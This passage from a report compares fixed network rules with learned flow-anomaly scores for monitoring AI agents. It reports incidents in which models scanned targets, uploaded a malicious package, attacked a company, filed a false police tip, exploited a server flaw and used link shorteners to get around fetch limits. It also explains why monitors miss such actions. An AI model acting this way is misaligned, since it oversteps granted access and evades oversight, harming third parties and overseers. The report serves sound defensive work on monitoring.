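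A learned score would probably have been less reliable. It might have flagged the scan of 9,000 targets, unless large scans were common in normal runs. It might have missed the upload of the malicious package, which went to the main public registry for Python software, because many coding agents contact that registry routinely. It might also have missed the attack on the real company, which may have added only a few destinations. If the score had been trained on earlier runs that used the open connection harmlessly, outside contact could also have scored as normal.

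Flow records can be useful even when a content monitor is available. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the harm as not real. A connection to a public address would have appeared in a flow record whatever the model wrote. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

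In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks evaluation partners to block all outside connections by default, except to the model's API. It also asks them to check this before every evaluation and to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity while it runs.

A rule against all outside contact does not work if an evaluation needs the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A detector trained on these runs would have learned a poor profile of normal traffic, since 21% of them included unsanctioned actions. The evaluators would have needed a list of permitted targets or a monitor that could read the agent's actions.

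### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's task on July 18 was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip about two months later. It notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

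The flow graph would have gained an edge from the agent to a site it had probably never visited. But for an agent that works on random pages, most destinations are new. If all of its 1,000 previous connections had gone to new sites, the probability of another new site under the simple link-probability model described earlier would be 1,001 in 1,002, and the surprise would be only 0.001.

Sending the form probably added a small upload, perhaps on the same connection that delivered the page. Using a search box can create similar traffic, so a learned flow score almost certainly would not have singled out the tip.

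A proxy that inspected web requests could have enforced a fixed rule, letting the agent read pages but holding any form submission for approval. This rule would also interrupt harmless tasks that involve forms, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents with read-only access can sometimes do more than read. A blocklist of police websites would have stopped this tip, but only if someone had anticipated the risk.

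Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

Flow records would probably not distinguish most of these actions from permitted work, because the difference is in the content of the requests. Link shorteners are a partial exception, since they are a recognisable type of destination and OpenAI's agents also used them. A detector that grouped websites by type could score visits to link shorteners as more anomalous, though it would also flag people's ordinary short links. Anthropic took the much simpler step of suspending live internet access for all its internal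 evaluations.

### Rules and learned scores on the same cases

The verdicts in the table are inferences, except that OpenAI's monitoring tool did raise an alert about the port sweep.

| Case | Fixed rule | Learned flow score | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board on OpenAI's package server | little help, because agents could use the server | might flag a sudden rise in volume | a permitted connection can acquire a harmful use |
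| Package server's contact with other outside sites | would flag it from May 26 | probably would too | egress rules must also cover servers that act for agents |
| Port sweep at OpenAI | could flag it | probably would too | an alarm helps only if someone acts on it |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | could flag an unregistered machine | good chance of flagging movement between machines | scoring suits networks with stable connections |
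| Anthropic's closed evaluations | would flag all seven runs | might flag the large scan but miss the others | one rule is enough if agents need no outside contact |
| UK AI Security Institute's open test | would need a list of permitted targets | doubtful | internet access makes harmful contact harder to define |
| False police tip | would need to inspect requests or block the site | almost no chance | one harmful request can look like ordinary browsing |
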